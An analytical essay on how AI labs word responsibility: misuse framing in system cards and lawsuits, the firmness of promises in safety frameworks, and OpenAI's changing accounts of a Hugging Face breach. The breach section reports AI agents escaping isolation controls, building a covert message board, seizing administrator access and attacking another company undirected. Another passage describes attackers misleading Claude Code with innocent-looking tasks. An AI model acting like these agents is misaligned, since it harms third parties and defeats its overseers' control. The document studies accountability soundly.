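The launch decision limited what malicious users could do, but it also put the model in more places where its own behaviour could cause harm, a risk the classifiers weren't designed to remove. In the system card, Anthropic explained that general release gave a misaligned model two more ways to do serious harm, by undermining research at other AI developers or decisions inside major governments. It still rated the overall risk from misaligned actions very low. Anthropic expected Fable to be about as well aligned as Mythos because the underlying model is the same.

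Anthropic doesn't fully control access either. It judged that a determined, highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of bypassing the safeguards on the model's biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. The thief would be to blame for the theft, but its chance of success would also depend on how much Anthropic had invested in security.

### Risk before and after safeguards

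Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* separates the model's capabilities from the safeguards Meta applied. Meta judged that, before safeguards, the model's chemical and biological capabilities were likely to reach the "high risk" category of its framework. With safeguards in place, it judged the residual risk acceptable. Meta said it tested Muse Spark both before and after applying safeguards because of the model's advanced reasoning.

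The first rating describes the model without safeguards, and the difference between the two ratings is the effect Meta attributes to its safeguards. The first rating is the relevant one if somebody steals the weights or gets round every safeguard. If a user gets dangerous help through Meta's own app, the people to question are those who judged the safeguards sufficient. A single rating of "acceptable" would not have shown how much depends on the safeguards.

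The same residual risk rating can describe two different situations. In July 2026 Meta reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had a residual risk of "moderate or lower" in every domain. For loss of control, this was a finding about the model, whose capabilities were already within that level. Where the model had reached "high risk", the rating was a claim that Meta's safeguards brought the risk down, and those safeguards could fail.

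The original Muse Spark assessment also covers only the model's use within Meta AI, the company's own assistant. If Meta offered the model in another way, with different users or filters, the "high risk" finding would still apply, but the reassuring one might not.

### Misuse as a defence in court

In a lawsuit, the framing can affect who pays. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They alleged that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages. The family's *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of design defect, failure to warn and negligence, all of which concern how a company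 makes and sells its product.

OpenAI answered in November 2025. Radio Royal's *OpenAI denies allegations ChatGPT is responsible for teenager's death* quotes its argument that, "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed" to the death, the cause was at least partly Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". OpenAI also argued that he should not have used ChatGPT without a parent's consent or bypassed its safeguards. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide* reports that the company pointed to its terms of use, which prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI denied ChatGPT had caused the death and argued that the chatbot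 had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as quoted in *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. According to Davies (2025), in *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager's suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*, Edelson also accused OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o to market without full testing. He accused it too of twice changing its Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models behave, to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm.

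Legal convention explains some of OpenAI's wording. A defendant in California usually has to raise every defence in its answer or risk losing any it leaves out, so lawyers list near-synonyms and add phrases like "in whole or in part". The list is therefore weaker evidence of what people at OpenAI believed than the same words would be in a system card.

"Unforeseeable" is the most important word in the list, because in California a product's maker generally can't escape liability by pointing to misuse it could reasonably have foreseen. The 2023 GPT-4 System Card listed advice or encouragement for self-harm among the harmful content an early version of the model could produce. OpenAI therefore knew about the general danger, although this doesn't prove it could have foreseen what happened in Adam's conversations. A lab that describes a kind of misuse in a system card will find it harder to argue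 later that nobody could have expected it.

OpenAI framed the case differently for the public. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published on the day of the filing, OpenAI expressed sympathy for the family and wrote that its response included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". The post doesn't mention misuse or the terms of use, so someone who read only the post would learn that OpenAI was contesting the case, but not that it attributed the harm partly to how Adam had used ChatGPT.

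On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, focusing on the company's decisions. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026) paraphrases them as arguing that OpenAI "engineered" ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, and reports that the complaints also allege insufficient safety testing. The complaints share large identical passages, so they should not count as eight independent judgements.

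Idaho's complaint, as quoted in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), blames harm on OpenAI's "reckless behavior and ChatGPT's uniquely dangerous features and content". This phrase faults both the company and the product, but the states also allege that the company designed those features.

The suits rely mainly on consumer protection law, which makes a misuse defence less useful than it was against the Raines. If OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT's safety, it did so whether or not a particular teenager broke the terms of use. The remedies also focus on the company's conduct. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose civil penalties and damages. These are still allegations, and the states' lawyers have as much reason to emphasise company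 decisions as OpenAI's lawyers had to emphasise misuse.

In its public response, OpenAI described the protections it had built, wrote that "no system can be perfect", and called for policies covering "the entire AI industry" instead of one company. This is close to a structural framing, and Shah's objection to the word "structural" applies to it. Rules for the whole industry may well be sensible, since OpenAI's competitors face similar pressures, but they wouldn't establish what OpenAI itself did.

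Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had used another framing in an interview that Iowa's attorney general quoted when announcing the suit. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Altman said "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Altman did not mention who causes the bad things, and he made accepting them the world's responsibility. He also left out that OpenAI itself decides which harms to accept when it releases a product, though he may be right that no useful technology is free of harm.

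### A precedent from the oil industry

Outside AI, *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2021) measured how the oil company's language shifted responsibility towards consumers. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes compared 180 company documents on climate change, including internal papers, peer-reviewed research and "advertorials" (paid advertisements in the form of opinion pieces) from The New York Times. They used software to find words and topics that were unusually common in one kind of document compared with another, then read the advertorials and coded how they framed climate change.

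In public, ExxonMobil preferred to talk about climate "risk" and consumers' "demand" for energy. Supran and Oreskes concluded that this language portrayed the company as a supplier meeting a need and individuals as responsible for emissions. They saw a parallel with tobacco companies, which had held smokers responsible for smoking. Oil companies have also used the argument in court. In 2018, a lawyer for Chevron told a federal judge in California that people's use of energy, not oil production, drove emissions.

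The study provides the norm for comparison that Stubbs calls for, because the researchers compared the advertorials with other texts from the same company. Some of the difference may come from the type of document, since scientists and advertisers write differently for reasons unrelated to blame. A Rockefeller charity that supports climate campaigns helped fund the research, which ExxonMobil dismissed as part of a litigation strategy. Other researchers can repeat the word counts regardless of who funded the study, but interpreting the frames depends more on judgement.

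The comparison with AI has limits too. Drivers who burn petrol are using it as the seller intended, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon is breaking the lab's rules. ExxonMobil's case is therefore less like the weapons risks in system cards than like the states' complaint about a chatbot designed to be agreeable, where the alleged harm comes from ordinary use. A similar study of AI labs would also need internal documents, which outsiders mostly don't have, although lawsuits may make some public.

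### When naming the attacker is accurate

"Misuse" is sometimes the right word. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers broke the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was helping with defensive security tests. An account that mentioned only Anthropic's decisions would leave out the attackers, whom other possible targets need to know about.

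Holding a lab responsible for everything its users do would also have drawbacks. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, including those from scientists doing useful work. A company that expected to be blamed for every misuse would probably block even more.

Describing a risk as misuse can also commit a lab to act. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' policies, lists measures against the unauthorised use of dangerous capabilities among their shared elements. When a lab writes in a framework that attackers may misuse a model, it is usually explaining its forward-looking responsibility to install safeguards. In its answer to the Raines, OpenAI instead used the word "misuse" to argue that it was not liable for a harm that had already occurred.

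A misuse framing hides a company decision if the company knew or should have known about the danger when it made a choice that affected how likely or harmful the misuse was, and readers can't find that choice in the document. Unless the lab prints the company-decision sentence beside it, the sentence about criminals and invoices hides the lab's decision to let the agent make payments without confirmation after seeing it obey hidden instructions.

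Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 passes this test on access and safeguards. Anthropic warns at length about malicious users, but it also states what it blocked, who could use the model without the blocks, and what it gave up to release the model sooner. In other cases, the lab has no decision to hide. If someone uses a chatbot to translate a threatening letter, the lab could hardly have prevented it without refusing to translate ordinary letters, and the person could have used a dictionary instead.

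The Raine case is harder to judge. The passage about misuse in OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit mentions only Adam's conduct. It hides a company decision if the testing and rule changes that Edelson described affected what ChatGPT told Adam. Readers can't tell from the filing whether they did, but a court can order OpenAI to produce records about it.

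## Reading the promises in safety frameworks

Outsiders can judge a lab's decision more easily if the lab promised beforehand how it would decide. Safety frameworks consist largely of such promises. Their exact wording has begun to matter legally, because California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework.

### The parts of a promise

A complete promise specifies who is promising and how firmly. It also specifies what has to happen before the promise applies, what the lab will then do, who decides, by when, and with what exceptions. Finally, it specifies what follows if the lab breaks its word.

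The verb shows how firm a promise is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, uses "will", "should", "may" and "aim to". Its statement "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" is a commitment that anyone can check against the publication dates. "Should" appears mainly in recommendations to the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following on its own. A lab uses "may" to give itself permission and "aim to" to promise an attempt.

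"We will make a significant effort" starts firmly, but "significant" is so vague that nobody outside the company could show that an effort was insignificant. "We expect to" introduces a forecast, so Anthropic could miss the target without breaking a promise.

In the policy's list of eight governance measures, "will" occurs 22 times and "may" once. If Anthropic confirms that somebody broke the policy in a way that created a material safety risk, it "will promptly notify the Board" and "may provide public notice". A reader who noticed only the firm verbs would miss that Anthropic does not promise to tell the public about a serious breach.

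The table below applies the eight questions to one clause from each of three labs. In its clause, Anthropic promises to hold back if it is well ahead of its competitors. OpenAI's clause comes from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework and covers models that reach Critical, the highest capability level. Google DeepMind's comes from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework and is about informing governments.

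| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises | "We" | OpenAI, through its framework | "We" |
| Verb | "will" | "require" | "aim to" |
| Condition | Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close | A model reaches Critical capability | The lab assesses that a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |
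| Action | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed | Put in place safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Share information with appropriate government authorities |
| Who decides | Not in the clause; elsewhere, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Not in the clause |
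| Deadline | None | Before development continues | None |
| Exceptions | The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Applies only where sharing would help to make AI safer |
| If the lab breaks it | Staff can report it; the board hears of serious cases, and the public may | Nothing in the clause | Nothing in the clause |

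Anthropic uses a firm verb, but attaches a condition that depends on facts about its competitors. It concedes that "in many cases" it won't have enough information to tell whether the clause applies, and will have to use its best judgement. The exception therefore depends on what Anthropic believes about its lead, so a change in that belief is enough to end the duty.

OpenAI sets the most exact condition, which *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

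Even so, OpenAI decides when a model has met the definition. After the Hugging Face breach, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Fortune (2026) that the model involved looked "awfully like" it met the Critical criteria. The founder of the Midas Project thought so too, on "a plain reading". OpenAI did not give that model the rating, which it first applied to Astra, according to its *Path to Astra*. The second half of the definition gives Calvin's reading some support, since the models had broken into a real company that nobody told them to attack. OpenAI could reply that the method wasn't "novel" or the target wasn't "hardened", and the framework gives outsiders no way to settle the question.

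OpenAI defines the condition much more exactly than the action it promises. In August it paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that some Astra training already met the new requirements, while a significant number of jobs stayed paused. This kept the promise only if the new controls "sufficiently" minimised the risk, which OpenAI also judged.

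Of the three clauses, Google DeepMind's has the weakest verb and lets the company decide which authorities are "appropriate". It is also the only one in which a lab promises to tell anyone outside the company.

### Anthropic's promise to hold back

Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm until the company had measures that would keep the risk acceptable. The promise dated from the first version, released in September 2023. It applied whenever Anthropic's own model was dangerous enough, although a footnote allowed the company to consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

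Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced this with promises that depend on competitors, and Anthropic has kept that approach through four later revisions. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must delay if it has a clear lead. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similar model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own safety measures are worse than theirs. Neither condition covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. In other cases, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

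The promise is therefore weaker, and Anthropic explains why. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It admits that the situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

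The argument is serious, though a company in a commercial race has an obvious interest in accepting it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

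In return, Anthropic added promises that are stronger than before because they specify who can say no. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in overseeing the company, must approve the Risk Report along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers.

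An April revision, version 3.1, only clarified the policy by adding that Anthropic remains free to pause development in any circumstances. Anthropic (2026) explains on its page of policy updates that this had always been true. A company can choose to be careful whether or not its policy says so. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30, 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. But if a pause rests only on Anthropic's freedom to pause, the company can end it whenever it likes.

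Small revisions can also weaken a promise. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats Anthropic had to guard against. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision "minor". It reasoned that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than an employee stealing the weights. That may be right, but Anthropic still lowered the requirement shortly before it had to meet it.

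A promise made in modest language can still be easy to check. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work, as "not hard commitments". One goal, set in February 2026 with a target date of January 1, 2027, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished on October 6, having compared its automated system with bounties it ran between April and September. Anthropic assessed its own work, but readers know what to ask for because the goal had a date and a standard of comparison, which "delay as needed" lacks.

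### OpenAI's promise about release

The best-known promise in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a "beta" version from December 2023, was not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). Under version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI can release a model with High capability if its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

The change from "medium" to "High" is a smaller retreat than it sounds, because the 2023 limit applied to a model's score after safeguards, whereas the 2025 levels describe what the model can do before them. For example, a model might be able to help a novice make a known pathogen but have filters that block nearly all such requests. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could have scored the filtered model "medium" and released it. Under the 2025 version, it would rate the model High, judge the filters sufficient and release it.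 The newer wording is clearer because readers learn that the underlying model is dangerous and that its safety depends on the filters.

The standard for release is harder to assess. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the change as "stronger requirements" for sufficiently minimising risks, on the grounds that safety will increasingly depend on real-world safeguards as models improve. A detailed reading published at the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomes the clearer structure and the new attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objects that the sections on safeguards generally contain nothing about the "level of assurance", meaning how sure OpenAI has to be that they work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

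OpenAI also added the exception for competitors that appears in the table. Its conditions include first confirming that the risks have really changed and publicly acknowledging the adjustment. Even so, OpenAI can now lower its requirements because of something another company did. The promise is now clearer about what triggers it, but it binds the company less.

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote, "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported more bluntly that OpenAI was rewriting a document that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI's sentence has a promiser and a firm verb but no deadline or named approver, and "evolve" doesn't show whether the requirements will become stricter. In September, OpenAI still applied version 2 of the framework to Astra.

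### Scores for twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them and who is in charge. For each company's score on each criterion, the paper gives supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

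Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. The gap between the median and this combined best score was widest in governance, where the two were 20% and 75%.

Some of the low scores come from vague wording. Most companies describe major steps like pausing development with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and don't make clear who has the final say or a veto. A company that already knows who can stop a release could fix this by editing one sentence.

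Other low scores come from missing content, which clearer wording would not fix. Most companies scored near zero on committing to look for kinds of risk not yet identified. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit. The median for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%. For loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do instead of measures they could apply.

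Risk tolerance, meaning how much risk a company will accept, falls between the two. Every company scored below 25% on defining it, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a way to measure them. A company can't replace "acceptable" with a number until it has decided on one, so the word may be vague because the company hasn't decided how much risk to accept.

The scores should be read with caution. All the researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, and they marked the frameworks against a model that one of them, Siméon Campos, had proposed with colleagues. The model draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. The researchers also concede that scoring involves judgement and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company that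 wrote firm promises and ignored them could therefore outscore one that did careful work and wrote little about it. Anthropic's 34% predates its February 2026 policy rewrite, so it doesn't apply to the current text.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Vague promises cause the most trouble when somebody tries to enforce them. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says this was the company's first launch to be treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI was being cautious, since it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold. But the phrase "the associated safeguards" doesn't specify which safeguards OpenAI meant.

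The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke California law by releasing a model without special safeguards that the company's safety framework requires. Fortune (2026) reported that this requirement applies to models with high cybersecurity risk. The safeguards are meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do, and are separate from safeguards against human hackers.

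OpenAI conceded that its wording was ambiguous, but on its reading a High rating in cybersecurity triggers the extra safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI held that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The two readings come down to a difference in the condition:

| Reading | Condition for the extra safeguards | Did GPT-5.3-Codex meet it? |
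|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | High cybersecurity capability | Yes, since OpenAI treated it as High |
| OpenAI | High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy | No, in OpenAI's judgement |

OpenAI's reading makes practical sense. A model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to do serious harm on its own initiative, however good it is at hacking. But a condition that important belongs in the framework. The reader who analysed version 2 when it appeared, ten months before anyone had a stake in this dispute, took cybersecurity to be the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, but wrote that a High rating "probably" triggers them. The Midas Project's reading was therefore more natural, though the wording left real doubt.

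The timing counts against OpenAI. It published its clarification in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, so outsiders first saw the narrower condition alongside the model that benefited from it. If OpenAI had corrected the framework beforehand, critics could have argued about whether the rule was wise, but they would have had no grounds to call the release a breach.

Anthropic handled a similar problem differently in 2024. It had replaced some tests of its models' autonomy, and its policy could be read as requiring it to update the policy as well. Anthropic listed this among the cases in which it "fell short of meeting the full letter" of its requirements, and then rewrote the ambiguous passage. Much less was at stake, since nobody was threatening Anthropic with a fine, but the case shows that a lab can choose the less favorable reading of its own policy.

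The charge against OpenAI remains an allegation. Fortune reported an accusation and a denial, and no court or regulator had ruled on either when the report appeared. OpenAI's later changes don't settle what the 2025 wording required in February, and they matter more for future disputes. A complaint about a later model would have to start from the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI now designates as its framework under the California law. OpenAI also announced misalignment monitoring for Astra whenever the model is used as an agent, including in training and testing, which leaves less room for the same argument.

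### Flexible tests and unnamed deciders

Labs have a good argument for flexible wording, because a rule written before the evidence comes in can turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's history supports this argument. Its 2023 policy required stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, Anthropic decided that the level of this ability it originally had in mind did not call for those safeguards. It also found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods, so it extended the interval to six months. By 2026 it had concluded that listing specific controls for future models is "overly rigid".

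Each of these corrections made a rule looser. Anthropic tightened other parts of the policy, and the 2024 revision added a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Still, the three-month rule had one advantage over a flexible rule, because its fixed deadline meant Anthropic had to report that it completed one round of tests three days late.

Scientific uncertainty justifies leaving the choice of test open. Nobody knew in 2023 which experiments would best reveal a dangerous model in 2026, and a lab that had to keep using an outdated test might miss the danger. But a lab doesn't need experimental results to write down who will read the evidence, who can stop a release and when they must decide, so scientific uncertainty can't be the reason a framework leaves those details out.

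Anthropic's current policy shows that a lab can name its decision-makers without specifying the tests. The policy asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on each Risk Report. Neither is independent, because the chief executive also has to keep the company in business, and the officer who carries out the policy also makes the judgement calls about what it means. Anthropic promises a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

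OpenAI could have written the disputed promise in a similar way: "Before we release a model rated High in cybersecurity, the head of safety will decide whether it needs safeguards against misalignment, and will publish the reasons with the system card." This wording would leave the head of safety free to consider autonomy or anything else that turns out to matter. The Midas Project could still have objected in February, but to a named person's reasons rather than to the framework's wording.

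## Reading an incident disclosure

A lab can write a safety framework without saying who will make each decision, because nothing has gone wrong yet. After an incident, somebody at the lab has already decided, and outsiders can ask who decided and what they knew. The Hugging Face breach is a good case for studying how a lab answers, because OpenAI described the same events several times in five weeks and changed its wording.

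### From July 16 to August 26

Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first account of the incident in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16. The company reported that an intruder had reached some of its internal datasets and credentials. It wrote that the intrusion was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", but it didn't know which model the agents ran on. It called the intruder "the attacker", informed law enforcement and apologized to its users for any disruption.

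The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI disclosed this contact in its August report but not in either of its blog posts. On July 20 it found evidence that its own models were behind the intrusion. On July 21 it published a post headlined "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation".

Updates followed on July 28 and 29. In the original post, OpenAI had written that a "pre-release model" took part, which suggested a product on its way to customers. A week later it explained that the model was a research prototype "never intended for public release", but it left the first description further down the page. Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem around the same time. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI added only seven bullet points and a plan to publish more of its side "in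 the coming weeks".

On August 26 OpenAI published a second blog post and a 38-page technical report. The same day, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which describes what they learned in six days on OpenAI's premises.

### The same facts in different words

The table groups OpenAI's statements by the fact they concern and codes each for actor, using the same codes as for the Astra card. Some statements mention a message board, which is the improvised one the agents used to contact one another.

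| Fact | Statement | Where | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident" | OpenAI, July headline | Company named |
| | "OpenAI models circumvented controls designed to isolate them" | OpenAI, August post | Model as actor |
| OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards | Safeguards "were intentionally not enabled" | OpenAI, July post | Agentless passive |
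| | "we did not enable the same level of safeguards" | OpenAI, August post | Company named |
| | "the models did not have OpenAI's deployed cyber safeguards" | OpenAI, August report | Model as actor |
| Staff saw warning signs before the breach | The implications "were not yet understood" | OpenAI, August post | Agentless passive |
| | "an internal team observed an agent" using the message board | OpenAI, August post | Company named |
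| The company could have reacted sooner | Early signals "should have triggered an earlier response" | OpenAI, August post | Other (signals) |
| | Early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" | OpenAI, August report | Other (signals) |
| People set the task | An evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation" | OpenAI, July post | Nominalisation |
| | Agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed" | OpenAI, August post | Other (no human) |

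In the July headline, OpenAI made itself the subject of "partner", a verb for helping. The headline refers to the break-in only with a noun, "security incident", and leaves out whose models caused it. The post's first paragraph identifies the models as OpenAI's.

The word "partner" was accurate but incomplete. The companies were working together, and the post ends with a friendly quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue. But within four days, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Delangue had met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release the details of the hack and provide $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence.

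Journalists named the actor that OpenAI's post had left out. The Associated Press' headline was *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), and Axios' was *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). "Blamed" suggests that OpenAI was making excuses, while "caused" matches what it had acknowledged. In the body of its article, however, Axios kept the passive from OpenAI's post, reporting that the safeguards "were intentionally reduced" for the test without saying who reduced them.

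In July, OpenAI justified leaving the safeguards off by saying that the test was "aimed at testing cyber vulnerabilities". In August, it repeated this justification but also included the omission in a section on causes, writing that "another factor for this incident was that we did not extend the powerful safeguards" to all internal tests. For someone trying to work out who should have prevented the harm, this is a bigger change than the switch from the passive to "we".

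The statement that the implications "were not yet understood" doesn't say who failed to understand them. It also covers only the "broader containment and alignment implications" of the message board, which somebody could fail to grasp even after seeing the board. OpenAI supplied most of the missing information in the next two sentences: a team had seen signs in late May, and the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know. In van Leeuwen's terms this is backgrounding, because a reader can recover much of what was left out. Quoting the first sentence alone will give the impression that nobody at OpenAI had noticed anything.

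The report describes an episode that the post omits. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. OpenAI wrote that responders "linked" the activity to a test that was using internal software "as an improvised message board". The wording could mean that the responders recognised the message board in June, or that OpenAI added the description later, once it knew what they had seen. If the responders recognised it in June, two groups of staff knew about the board before July 5, and "not yet understood" becomes harder to defend.

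The on-call staff then "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". OpenAI doesn't identify who received this advice or who decided to let the test continue. Axios reported that the staff "determined" the test did not need to be stopped, which attributes the decision to them. They may have made it, but OpenAI wrote only that they gave advice.

Two almost identical sentences appeared on the same day, one with "should have" and the other with "could have". Both appeal to "the benefit of hindsight", but "should" still means that OpenAI fell short of a standard, while "could" means only that an earlier response was possible. Fortune and Axios both quoted the "could" version from the report, so their readers got the weaker admission. Both versions make "signals" the subject and use the noun "response" without naming who might have responded. Axios named the company in its opening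 words, "OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

Two groups of writers may have edited the same sentence differently. Legal caution may also explain the difference, because a lawyer would prefer "could". OpenAI described outside lawyers as "key partners" in its response to the incident, and Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that same week. But the post carried the same legal risk and contains "should", so the company evidently had no firm rule against the stronger word.

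The clause about "dangerous actions that no human directed" is well supported as a description of the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody told the agents to attack that company, and one of them reasoned in writing that doing so was "arguably unauthorized". But people at OpenAI had set the models to attacking software and had chosen the 898 tasks, including 198 that, by OpenAI's count, none of its models had ever solved. "Directed" covers only the last step before the harm, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned against looking at that step alone. A reader who hasn't seen the July sentence about prompting the models to pursue "advanced exploitation" could take the clause to mean that the models started hacking on their own.

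### What became clearer by August

In July, OpenAI described the break-in mainly in terms of what the models did. The section of its post called "What happened during this incident" has 15 sentences. The models are the main subject of seven, which cover the whole route from the test to Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI or its security team is the subject of four, in which the company estimates capabilities, discovers the activity, works with Hugging Face and is grateful. One of these four mentions that OpenAI ran the test without its usual filters, but none of the 15 has the company as the subject of a verb for a mistake.

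In its July post, after describing how the models got into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its "security team discovered this anomalous activity internally". The sentence makes clear who made the discovery but not what they discovered. Because of its position, "this" seems to refer to the break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's August report, the alert on July 19 concerned unusual activity inside OpenAI's own research systems. On July 20, its responders connected that activity to the break-in, after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asking Hugging Face about them. By then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and published its notice. The July post wasn't false, since its next sentence credited Hugging Face with detecting the activity on its own servers, but it gave OpenAI a larger part in the discovery than the August report supports.

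In its July 28 update, OpenAI wrote that it had "not identified any other activity" as severe as the compromise of Hugging Face. In August it disclosed that agents had gained full administrator access to one of its own research clusters on July 19. Axios drew attention to the 956 stored secrets the agents could read there. OpenAI's staff were already repairing the damage in the early hours of July 20, more than a week before the update. The statement is defensible if "other activity" meant attacks on other companies, the subject of the next bullet point. But OpenAI didn't say what the phrase covered, and readers in July had no reason to think it excluded the company's own systems.

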